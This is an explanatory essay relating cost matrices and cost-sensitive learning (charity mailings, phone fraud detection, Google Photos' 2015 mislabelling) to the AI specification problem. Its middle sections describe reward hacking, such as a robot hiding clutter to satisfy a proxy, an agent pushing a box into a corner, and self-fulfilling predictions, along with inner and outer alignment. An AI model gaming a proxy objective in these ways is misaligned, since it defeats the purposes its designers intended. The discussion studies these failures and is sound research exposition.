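# Cost-sensitive learning and the AI specification problem

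## What a cost matrix is and what the specification problem is

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning for problems where some mistakes are worse than others. Most learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which counts every error equally. But missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless biopsy, and a bank loses more on a bad loan than by turning away a good customer. In cost-sensitive learning, the designer expresses these differences as numbers, usually in a table called a cost matrix, and the system chooses the decision with the lowest cost on average.

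The specification problem is the difficulty of writing down an objective that matches what the designer wants. The concept comes from AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. A system can score well on a badly written objective while doing something its designer never wanted. Researchers in cost-sensitive learning were putting numbers on what a machine should avoid well before most of this safety literature existed, which raises the question of how much of the problem they had already encountered.

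### The cost matrix

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one class from a fixed list, the label set. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, such as card payments marked fraudulent or legitimate. For a new case x, many classifiers also estimate the probability that it belongs to each class j, written P(j | x).

The entry C(i, j) in a cost matrix is the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j. Rows stand for predictions and columns for the truth, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The costs need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the source of much of the standard theory, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness. The rule for using the matrix is to choose the class i with the lowest expected cost:

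expected cost of predicting i = Σⱼ P(j | x) × C(i, j)

For each label it could output, the system multiplies the label's cost under each possible truth by the probability of that truth and adds up the results. It then outputs the label with the lowest total.

If every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0, the rule reduces to picking the most probable class. Maximizing accuracy is therefore equivalent to using a cost matrix with a 1 in every off-diagonal cell, and a designer who never thinks about costs uses that matrix by default.

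With two classes the rule becomes a single number. Call the classes positive (1) and negative (0), and let p be the probability that the case is positive. Suppose correct predictions cost nothing. Predicting positive goes wrong only if the case is negative, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP), where C(FP), short for C(1, 0), is the cost of a false positive. Predicting negative has expected cost p × C(FN), where C(FN), or C(0, 1), is the cost of a false negative. Predicting positive is at least as cheap when

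(1 − p) × C(FP) ≤ p × C(FN)

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Take a screening test for a disease, where a false alarm costs 1 and a missed disease costs 9:

| | Patient is healthy | Patient has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Predict healthy | 0 | 9 |
| Predict disease | 1 | 0 |

The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. For a patient with a 15% chance of having the disease, predicting "healthy" has an expected cost of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, and predicting "disease" has an expected cost of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The right decision is to treat the patient as ill, although the patient is probably well. At a 5% chance, the expected costs are 0.45 and 0.95, so the right decision is to treat the patient as healthy.

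Elkan considers the essence of cost-sensitive learning to be that it can be right to act as if the less probable class were true. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his figures, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. By these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it passes about 23%. The costs here differ from case to case, which the simple table leaves out.

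Doctors can work backwards from the risk at which a patient would act to how he weighs the two possible errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so his threshold implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. People who cannot fill in a cost matrix may still be able to name the risk at which they would act.

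Elkan sets out two "reasonableness" conditions for a cost matrix, which together require that a wrong label always cost more than the right one: C(1, 0) > C(0, 0) and C(0, 1) > C(1, 1). If only the first fails, the lowest-cost policy is to label everything positive, whatever the evidence. If only the second fails, it is to label everything negative. The conditions rule out matrices that make no sense, but a matrix can meet them and still misstate what the hospital cares about. For example, a matrix that assigns a missed disease a cost of 9 passes, and so does one that assigns it a cost of 9,000.

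Elkan also found a less obvious mistake in a cost matrix published with a well-known set of German credit data. In that matrix, refusing a loan costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if the applicant would have repaid. Approving a loan costs 5 if the applicant defaults and 0 if the applicant repays. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards in either case, so the two refusal entries should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the other entries. If the bank handles one customer for each of the four entries, it ends up 4 units poorer, and if it makes four loans that are repaid, it ends up 4 units richer. The difference between these outcomes is 8 units, but the matrix gives a difference of 6.

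This error doesn't change the bank's decisions. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding a constant to any column of the matrix leaves every decision the same. Subtracting 1 from the column for customers who would repay gives a coherent matrix in which refusal always costs 0 and a good loan earns 1. Under both versions, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number doesn't change the decisions either. With two classes, decisions depend only on the threshold, so a matrix can record the costs incorrectly and still lead to the right decisions.

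A designer can bring in the costs either after training or during it. The first way is to train as usual, estimate the probabilities, and apply the matrix when making each decision. The second is to change the mix of training examples or give some of them more weight in the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. For a learner with a default threshold of 0.5, the designer multiplies the number of negative examples by C(FP)/C(FN), which in the screening case means keeping one healthy patient in nine. Elkan derived the general formula but argued against relying on it, because changing the mix has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

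### What the rule takes for granted

Given its inputs, the expected-cost rule is simply correct. The assumptions are in the inputs, and there are four that a designer has to make before the table is any use:

1. The designer knows the costs. Ling and Sheng write that the field usually assumes a matrix that is "given and known". LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the university in Munich, adds that where the costs are unknown, experts must specify them or a system must learn them.
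2. The costs are stationary, meaning that they stay the same between the day someone writes them down and the day the system acts on them.
3. The costs are exhaustive. Everything that makes one decision worse than another shows up somewhere in the table, although the researcher Peter Turney had by 2000 catalogued many kinds of cost besides misclassification.
4. The label set stays fixed, and the truth is always one of the classes on it.

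The fourth assumption matters more than it seems to. The probabilities P(j | x) add up to 1 across the listed classes, so the formula cannot represent an object that belongs to none of them. The rule still gives such an object whichever listed label has the lowest expected cost, unless the designer has added a row for abstention (declining to answer, at a stated cost). The matrix also gets harder to fill in as classes are added, because every kind of mistake needs its own cost, and the number of kinds grows from two with two classes to ninety with ten.

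A fifth assumption, which neither Elkan nor Ling and Sheng spell out, is that the prediction does not change what is true. In the formula, the probability of each true class depends on the case x, not on the label i that the system chooses. This is reasonable for a scan, because the program's output does not affect whether a tumour is there. It is less reasonable for a loan, because a refusal might itself push a struggling applicant into default. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, discuss a question-answering system whose answers affect the world. Such a system can learn to produce self-fulfilling prophecies, outputs that make later data easier to predict. A cost matrix has no entry for this effect, because its columns take the true class as fixed before the system answers.

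### The specification problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning about this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it is running, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The condition about interference matters because a wrong purpose is much less dangerous in a machine that someone can stop and correct in time.

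Later writers turned the warning into a distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. Kenton and colleagues, who take these terms from Ortega and Maini, define misspecification as a mistake that creates a difference between the two. They use "specification" to cover the training data and the learning algorithm as well as the stated objective. A designer can therefore write a good objective and still misspecify the system by training it on the wrong examples.

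Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The formula that produces the score is the reward function, and the agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. The agent takes a series of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier labels each case separately. The agent aims for a high total score over the whole series.

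In chess, the reward function is easy to write. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to everything else, which captures what a player wants. In more complex domains, he considers an accurate reward function difficult and perhaps impossible to write. The designer then uses a proxy reward, which is written down or learned from data, in place of the true reward they have in mind.

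*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments built around this distinction. The agent observes one score, the reward function, but the researchers judge it by a hidden score, the performance function, which stands for what they want. The paper calls a failure a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box lies in the way. Pushing the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, doesn't reduce the visible score but lowers the hidden score by 10 points. An agent that does this to take the short route has made no error about the task as written.

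Reward misspecification is a fault in the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any failure of the proxy to preserve the order of preference that the true reward implies. Doubling every reward preserves that order, so it isn't misspecification, just as doubling every entry in a cost matrix changes no decision.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot that has to minimise visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. They collected firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, and argue that such failures persist with foundation models, the large systems trained on internet-scale data.

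Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Their example is again a cleaning robot. Suppose that an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are each worth 1 point when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms that it ranks higher is truly worse. Whether an omission does harm depends on how the omitted part compares with the rest.

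Safety of this kind is rare, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard almost no proxy can meet is too restrictive. It also argues that a good definition of hacking needs a threshold, since a slightly less than ideal result does not necessarily mean the proxy has been hacked. Skalse and colleagues ask whether optimising a proxy could ever make things worse, while *Correlated Proxies* asks how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking.

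*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment means making the loss or reward function match what the designer intends. Inner alignment means making the goal that a trained system itself pursues, if it pursues one, match that function. The designer writes the cost matrix, so a wrong one is a failure of outer alignment.

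### One problem or two

Formally, the cost matrix is a special case of the later theory. If the classifier is treated as an agent whose only action is to output a label i, for which it receives a reward of −C(i, j), then choosing the lowest expected cost is the same as choosing the highest expected reward. If the hospital in the screening example regards a missed disease as 9 times as bad as a false alarm but writes down 8, the threshold moves from 0.1 to about 0.111, and patients whose risk lies between those figures go home when they should have had further tests. The new threshold has a lower expected cost than the old one under the written matrix but a higher expected cost under the true costs, so the written and true costs form a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

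This mistake does little harm, though. It affects only patients in that narrow band, and for each of them the extra expected cost is at most about a ninth of a false alarm. An example in Van Roy's notes turns out much worse. An agent can reach a very valuable goal only by passing through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 unit per step. After reaching the goal, it drops back to a starting state, where it usually stays for a long time. Because the intermediate state leads to the goal, the designer gives it a reward one-twentieth the size of the goal's. The best policy under this proxy is to enter the intermediate state and never leave, which actually loses 1 unit at every step, the worst average any policy can achieve. The proxy was off by a modest fraction of the reward at stake, but the agent failed completely because it acted on the error repeatedly.

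There is some experimental evidence that the kind of error matters as well. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulated tasks such as controlling traffic and setting pandemic restrictions. Some measured the right things but gave them the wrong relative weights, some substituted a different measure, such as average speed for commuting time, and one monitored only part of the system. By the paper's count, the true reward fell in one of the four cases of wrong weights, three of the four substitutions, and the single case of partial monitoring.

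A wrong number in a cost matrix seems most like a wrong weight, the mildest group here, whereas a missing cost or a missing class seems more like the other groups. Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the results are mixed even among the wrong weights. In an Atari game that is listed as harmless in the tally, longer training on the faulty proxy eventually lowered the true reward. Errors in a cost matrix can also be large. For example, a hospital that assigns the same cost to every mistake will send home a patient with a 49% chance of disease. The expected cost of that decision is 4.41, compared with 0.51 for further tests.

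The formal fit is easy to show, but it doesn't settle whether, in practice, a wrong cost matrix is a small instance of a wrong reward function or a different thing. If a designer assigns the wrong cost to an error, somebody can find the mistake by looking at the table. When the robot hides the clutter, however, it does something that no cell in any table covered.

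## Charity mailings and phone fraud: costs that were unknown or changed

Someone can spot a wrong entry in a cost matrix only if they know the right one. Two problems that occupied the field around 2000 were choosing whom a charity should write to and detecting fraud on cellular phone accounts. Neither had a single correct set of costs to check against, because a letter was worth more for some donors than for others and the cost of missing a fraud changed over time. Researchers looked for ways to make good decisions without assuming that costs were known and constant.

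### The donation contest

The KDD Cup is a contest that accompanies the yearly KDD conference on data mining. The 1998 data came from Paralyzed Veterans of America, a charity with more than 13 million donors in its database. In June 1997 the charity mailed an appeal to 3.5 million of them, with address labels and note cards enclosed as a gift. The contest covered 191,779 of these recipients, who are described in *Documentation to Accompany KDD-CUP-98* (1998) by Epsilon, one of the contest's sponsors. They were "lapsed" donors, who had last given 13 to 24 months earlier. About 5.1% responded, giving an average of about $15.62.

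Contestants saw the outcome for about half of these people and had to predict the size of the gift from each of the other 96,367. A letter cost $0.68. The organizers counted a letter as sent if the predicted gift was above that amount, and scored each entry by the gifts those people had really made, minus the cost of the letters. KDnuggets (1998), a newsletter for the field, published the results:

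| Who receives a letter | Letters | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 96,367 | $10,560 |
| Winning entry (GainSmarts) | 56,330 | $14,712 |
| Second (SAS) | 55,838 | $14,662 |
| Third (Quadstone) | 57,836 | $13,954 |
| Eleventh of 21 | 62,432 | $10,720 |
| Last | 1,551 | −$54 |

Nine of the 21 entries earned less than the charity would have made by writing to everyone. The winner did better by leaving out 40,037 people whose letters had cost about $27,200 and brought in about $23,100 in donations. Someone who knew in advance exactly who would give could have earned about $72,800, far more than even the best entries.

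Epsilon's documentation has a section headed "Cost matrix". It contains one number, the $0.68. The contestants had to estimate the rest.

### A separate threshold for each donor

It is easiest to write this problem down in terms of benefits. Zadrozny (2005), in *One-Benefit Learning*, recommends this because benefits are plain cash flows measured from a baseline of $0, whereas some costs are really forgone profits, the confusion that Elkan found in the German credit matrix. If a person would give g dollars, the table is:

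| | Person would give | Person would not give |
|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | g − 0.68 | −0.68 |
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the person gives, a letter has an expected benefit of

p × (g − 0.68) − (1 − p) × 0.68 = p × g − 0.68

so the charity should write whenever p > 0.68 / g.

The gift g differs from person to person. A designer who used a single matrix might fill in the average gift of $15.62, which gives everyone a threshold of about 4.4%. The charity would then not write to a donor who has a 3% chance of giving but would probably give $50. Her own threshold is 0.68 / 50, or about 1.4%, and a letter to her brings in 0.03 × $50 = $1.50 on average, for a profit of $0.82. The charity would, however, write to a man with an 8% chance of giving $5, and lose $0.28 on average.

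Mistakes of this kind don't cancel out in the donation data. According to Epsilon, the charity had found that the people most likely to respond often give the least. A model that predicted only who would respond would therefore select small donors and drop large ones from future mailings, and the lost revenue would offset the gain from a higher response rate.

In Elkan's credit card example, costs also differed from case to case, but the bank knew the amount of each payment before deciding. A charity learns the size of a gift only when it arrives. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001), therefore estimated each person's probability of giving and the size of the gift, and used both in the decision. In Zadrozny's later notation, the fixed entry B(i, j) becomes a function B(i, j, x), which gives the benefit of choosing i when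 the truth is j for person x.

Gift sizes are hard to estimate because the training data contain amounts only for people who gave, and those people aren't typical of the whole list. If likely donors give less, a model fitted to past gifts is fitted mostly to small ones, and it may underestimate what an unlikely donor would send. Economists call this sample selection bias. Zadrozny and Elkan adapted a correction by the economist James Heckman, which in its standard form first estimates each person's chance of appearing in the sample and then uses that estimate to help predict the amount. They reported that their methods did well on the donation data against MetaCost, an earlier general technique that relabels the training examples with their lowest-cost class and trains an ordinary classifier on them.

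The probabilities have to be right too, and a good ranking of donors isn't enough. If one person is likelier to give than another, the charity still doesn't know whether either of them is above their own threshold. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, compared several ways of estimating the probability while keeping the estimates of gift size the same:

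| How the probability of a gift was estimated | Profit |
|---|---|
| Decision tree pruned for accuracy | $0 |
| Naive Bayes, raw scores | $9,531 |
| The same 5% or so for everyone | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes, corrected scores | $14,642 |
| Decision tree, corrected scores | $14,741 |

The tree in the top row was about 95% accurate. It predicted that nobody would give, so the charity would have sent no letters and earned nothing.

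Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each fact about a person as separate evidence, ranked donors well, but its probabilities were too extreme. Using the raw scores to choose recipients, the charity would have done worse than by writing to everyone. The correction was to sort the people in the training data by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and replace each score with the fraction of that group who had actually given. This added about $5,100 without changing the costs.

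The correction for decision trees dealt with a different problem, estimates based on too few people. A tree sorts people into ever smaller groups, and one group in the training data had 30 members, of whom 15 had given. Taken at face value, that is a 50% chance of a gift, so the charity should write to anyone in the group who might give more than $1.36. The corrected method ignores groups of fewer than 200 people and uses the larger group that contains them. In that larger group, 616 of 11,667 people had given, about 5.3%, so the gift has to be nearly $13 for a letter to be worth sending.

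Writing to everyone makes a profit of $10,560. The gift estimates alone raise this to $12,252, as the row with the same probability for everyone shows. Better probabilities add about another $2,500.

The best result in the table is $29 higher than the contest winner's, but this means very little. One person in the test data gave $500, and the spread of profits per letter implies a standard error of roughly $1,300 on the winner's total. Zadrozny and Elkan also worked after the contest, when the outcomes were public, and informally based their choice of input fields on a later winning submission. The gap between the raw and corrected naive Bayes scores is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

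*Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) simplifies the problem by combining probability and amount into one quantity Z, the money a person sends, which is usually zero. The best policy is to write to everyone whose expected Z is above the cost of a letter, and a wrong decision costs the difference between Z and the cost of the letter. This cost is hard to minimize directly because it jumps whenever a decision flips, so learning algorithms minimize a smoother loss function instead. Scott proved that for several common substitutes, getting close to the lowest possible loss guarantees getting close to the lowest possible real cost. For one of them, the hinge loss, the real cost exceeds its minimum by no more than the loss exceeds its own. A designer can therefore train on one of these substitutes with a guarantee about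 the real cost, as long as that cost is the one that matters.

### When the data show only what was tried

Zadrozny points out that everyone in the donation training data had received a letter, and sending nothing was worth $0 by definition, so the benefits of sending a letter and of sending nothing were both known for every person. This is unusual. A shop that chooses among several catalogues learns what a customer bought after receiving one catalogue, but not what the same customer would have bought after receiving another. Doctors have the same problem with treatments.

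Zadrozny's solution is to give more weight to the rarer choices. Suppose that a shop sent its garden catalogue to one in five customers of a certain kind. Each of those customers then counts five times, standing in for four similar people who received something else. In general, the estimated benefit of a new policy is

(1 / m) × Σ b / P(y | x)

where m is the number of past records and the sum covers those in which the old choice y matches what the new policy would do. Here b is the benefit the shop observed, and P(y | x) is the probability that it made choice y for a customer like x.

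She tested this on simulated customers, so the true answer was known. One policy had a true average benefit of 192.74. Averaging only the records that agreed with the policy gave 180.74, while the weighted estimate was 191.86. But the method works only if every choice had some chance of being made for every kind of customer. If the shop never sent the garden catalogue to people in flats, it can't learn from its records what they would have bought from it.

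The $0 for sending nothing is an assumption of the same kind, since it is right only if nobody gives without being asked. If a donor would have sent $15 anyway, the letter cost the charity $0.68, but the contest counted it as a profit of $14.32. Contestants could not have corrected for this from responses to the mailing alone, because everyone in the data had received the letter.

### Letters that change later gifts

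The contest score also counted only the money from one mailing, although Epsilon says the charity particularly wanted to win back lapsed donors, because the longer someone goes without giving, the less likely they are to give again. A $10 gift counted the same whether the donor never gave again or gave every year for the next decade, which would be worth far more to the charity.

Pednault, Abe and Zadrozny (2002), in *Sequential cost-sensitive decision making with reinforcement learning*, addressed this by treating the mailings as a series of connected decisions. In reinforcement-learning terms, the donor's situation at each mailing is the state, sending a letter or not is the action, and the reward is any gift minus the cost of the letter. The value of an action then includes its later consequences:

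value of action a in state s = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later money count slightly less than money today. An agent learning a game would use the same formula.

A letter's effect on later gifts can change whether the charity should send it. Suppose a lapsed donor has a 3% chance of responding to a letter with $15. The letter brings in $0.45 on average and costs $0.68, so by the contest's measure it isn't worth sending. But if a donor who responds becomes active again, and this is worth another $12 in later gifts after postage, the letter is worth 0.03 × $27 = $0.81, and the charity should send it. Conversely, a letter that earns $0.22 today is a mistake if it makes the donor tired of appeals and reduces later profit by $0.30.

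Pednault and colleagues tested their approach on about two years of monthly promotions derived from the contest data. It outperformed the usual practice of choosing the best recipients for each promotion separately. This is good evidence that the one-mailing objective brought in less money than was possible, although it comes from past records, not a new campaign. Zadrozny later remarked that in marketing generally, nobody can "reset" real customers and try a different mailing on them.

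This version of the problem has a reward function and a policy instead of a cost matrix, so by 2002 cost-sensitive researchers were already using the formal setting of the later safety literature. They had also dropped the assumption that a decision doesn't change the truth, since a letter this month can affect who gives next month. If the reward leaves out the annoyance of people who never give, a policy that writes to them every month repeats the same mistake each time, as Van Roy's agent did.

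### Fraud and the case against accuracy

In the 1990s, thieves could copy a cellular phone's identity and make calls on its owner's account. A detector for this fraud flags suspicious accounts for staff to investigate. If it misses a fraud, the phone company loses money on the calls, and if it raises a false alarm, it wastes the staff's time. Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost worked on this problem in a 1997 paper. Their later paper, *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, explains that one set of costs was inadequate because the costs changed with staffing and reimbursement, and the amount of fraud changed monthly.

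In 1998 Provost, Fawcett and Ron Kohavi argued against the standard practice of comparing learning methods by their accuracy. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and Provost and Fawcett find it hard to imagine a real application where they are. Accuracy also works badly when one class is rare. If 999 accounts in 1,000 are legitimate, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, and a useful detector may well score lower. The decision tree that earned no money for the charity failed in this way.

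The obvious remedy, comparing methods by their expected cost, requires someone to know the costs and the amount of fraud when the company will use the detector, which may be years after it was built. Provost and Fawcett, citing the 1998 paper, say that in many domains a precise and fixed specification of these numbers is "not just unlikely, it is impossible". This is close to Van Roy's doubt that anyone can write an accurate reward function for a complex domain. But Provost and Fawcett were worried about the numbers, and took it for granted that the two kinds of error were the right things to count.

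### Keeping every detector that might be best

Their solution was to postpone the choice. A company can measure a detector's performance without knowing any costs by recording its hit rate H (the share of frauds it catches) and its false alarm rate F (the share of legitimate accounts it flags). An ROC graph shows each detector as a point, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. A perfect detector is at the top left, a detector that never flags anything is at the bottom left, and one that flags everything is at the top right.

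The costs come in afterwards. Let π be the share of accounts that are fraudulent. The expected cost per account is

π × (1 − H) × C(FN) + (1 − π) × F × C(FP)

where the left-hand term is the cost of missed frauds and the right-hand term is the cost of false alarms. Two detectors, with rates (F₁, H₁) and (F₂, H₂), have the same expected cost when the extra frauds that one catches are worth exactly as much as its extra false alarms:

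π × C(FN) × (H₂ − H₁) = (1 − π) × C(FP) × (F₂ − F₁)

Dividing both sides gives the slope of the line that joins them:

(H₂ − H₁) / (F₂ − F₁) = [(1 − π) × C(FP)] / [π × C(FN)]

All the detectors on a line with this slope cost the same, and those on lines closer to the top left cost less. The best detector is the first point that a line with this slope touches as it slides down from the top left.

Provost and Fawcett's example has five legitimate cases for every fraudulent one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 5/25, or 1/5. To see the effect, imagine three detectors and a company with 100 fraudulent accounts and 500 legitimate ones, where each false alarm costs 1:

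| Detector | Frauds caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1,275 |
| B | 65 | 100 | 135 | 975 |
| C | 95 | 200 | 205 | 325 |

A and C cost the same when a miss is about 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio rises above that, the company should switch from A to C, which it can do without training a new model. The manager only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 3.9, not its exact value.

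Detector B is not the best choice at any ratio, because it lies below the straight line from A to C on the graph. The company can reach any point on that line by randomly assigning some accounts to A and the rest to C. If it assigns three in seven accounts to C, it gets the same 20% false alarm rate as B but catches about 69% of frauds instead of 65%.

The ROC convex hull is the outer boundary of all the points, like a string stretched over the top of them. Provost and Fawcett proved that for any pair of error costs and any amount of fraud, a detector at one of the hull's corners has the lowest expected cost of any available detector. A company can therefore keep the detectors at the corners, discard the rest, and choose among them when it knows more about its costs and the amount of fraud.

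The hull also shows when uncertainty about costs matters. In another of their examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250, again with five negatives for each positive. The slope is then between 1/5 and 1/2, and in their graph the same classifier is best throughout that range, though its threshold needs adjusting. For slopes between 1/2 and 3, however, three classifiers are each best in part of the range, so a manager would have good reason to spend money on finding out the costs.

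A detector that estimates probabilities needs another adjustment when the amount of fraud changes. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, derived a rule that multiplies the estimate for each class by the class's new frequency and divides by its old one. Suppose that half of the training examples were fraudulent, but only one account in six is fraudulent when the detector is in use. An account that the detector rates at 60% then has only about a 23% probability of fraud. With a miss 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is about 4%, so the company should still investigate.

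Margineantu's rule assumes that the new frequencies are known and that fraudulent accounts still look the way they did in training. The hull also depends on the second assumption. If there is more fraud of the same kind, a detector's hit rate stays the same and only the slope changes. But if thieves learn to imitate their victims' calling habits, the hit rate falls, and the company is choosing among points that are no longer correct.

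### Which costs to count

These methods work well when the rows and columns of the cost table are already decided but some of the numbers are unknown. The mailing researchers estimated a different benefit for each donor, and the fraud researchers put off choosing a cost ratio until they had to. Neither approach helps a designer notice that something is missing from the table.

The convex hull reduces each detector to two rates, which don't show who receives the false alarms. Two detectors might both catch 80% of frauds and flag 5% of legitimate accounts, but one spreads its false alarms evenly while the other directs nearly all of them at customers who have just moved to a new city and are calling new numbers. Both detectors occupy the same point on the graph, so no slope can rank one above the other. Provost and Fawcett extended their result beyond expected cost to any measure that improves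 with more hits and fewer false alarms, but those measures don't depend on who receives the false alarms either.

In the mailing problem, better data could improve the estimate of what a donor would give, but the charity would still have to decide whether to care about this year's profit, a donor's lifetime giving, or the patience of people who don't want more letters. The contest data already included two years of mailing and giving history. The organizers used it to score a single letter, while Pednault and colleagues used it to score a long series because they had decided that later gifts should count.

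## Google Photos in 2015 and Stuart Russell's reading of it

A charity deciding whether to send a letter, or a phone company deciding whether to investigate an account, has only two options. A program that labels photographs chooses among thousands of words, so it can make far more kinds of mistake than anyone has time to consider. One of these mistakes embarrassed Google in 2015. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading writer on AI safety, later blamed it on the costs Google had assigned to errors.

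### The incident

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to label the people, places and things in users' pictures. That June, software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a comparison that racists have used as an insult for centuries. The app mislabelled 80 photos, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021).

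Google apologized and stopped using the label. According to Business 2 Community, Google engineer Yonatan Zunger also described two longer-term fixes: taking more care when applying certain words to photos of people, and recognizing dark-skinned faces better.

The block lasted for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) described a similar test with 44 images. The app couldn't find baboons or orangutans either, which it had found for WIRED, so Google had apparently widened the block.

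It is unclear whether Google still withholds the label in late 2026, as nobody seems to have published a newer test. Google changed the search in 2024, when it began letting people use everyday language and introduced Ask Photos, which runs on its Gemini models. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but users also complain about other simple searches, so the cause may just be poor search. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got results for "hemp" but none for "cannabis", so Google probably still filters some words.

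### When a label is an action

Borrowing Wiener's phrase, Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible* that the purpose put into an ordinary classifier is usually to maximize predictive accuracy. In his view, whether this is a good purpose depends on the classifier's role in the larger system.

In a purely perceptual role, the network only passes information to another part of the system, which decides what to do. It might report a 70% probability that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30% probability that it is a Norwich terrier, two breeds that are hard to tell apart. Russell sees no problem with accuracy as the objective here. Even a safe superintelligent machine would need perception that is as accurate and well calibrated as possible. Perception is well calibrated if things given a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

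Posting a label on someone's photo is an action with consequences. Unless every label is right, the designer must supply a loss function, or cost matrix, that gives the cost of mistaking an object of type A for one of type B. Russell considers it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimized a fixed loss function with the same cost for every error. Labelling a person as a gorilla would then have counted as no worse than confusing the two terriers. He argues that the public relations disaster showed this was not the true loss function of Google or its users.

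Some invented costs show how much this could matter. Suppose that labelling a person as a gorilla costs 1,000, labelling a gorilla as a person costs 1, and showing no label costs 0.5. If a photo must show one or the other, the expected costs are:

| Chance that the photo shows a person | Label "gorilla" | Label "person" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
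| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

If the two errors had equal costs and the app could not abstain, it would show "gorilla" in all three cases, because that is always the more probable label. With the example's costs, it would show nothing in the first two cases and "gorilla" in the third. The label is worth showing only if the chance that the photo shows a person is below 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.05%.

### Nearly a million costs

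A cost matrix for k labels needs k(k − 1) costs. That is 90 for ten labels, 999,000 for 1,000 labels and nearly 4 million for 2,000. A person who set one cost every ten seconds would need about 2,775 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to fill in the table for 1,000 labels. Russell, who writes of thousands of labels and millions of costs, concludes that Google would have found it very difficult to specify the numbers even if it had tried.

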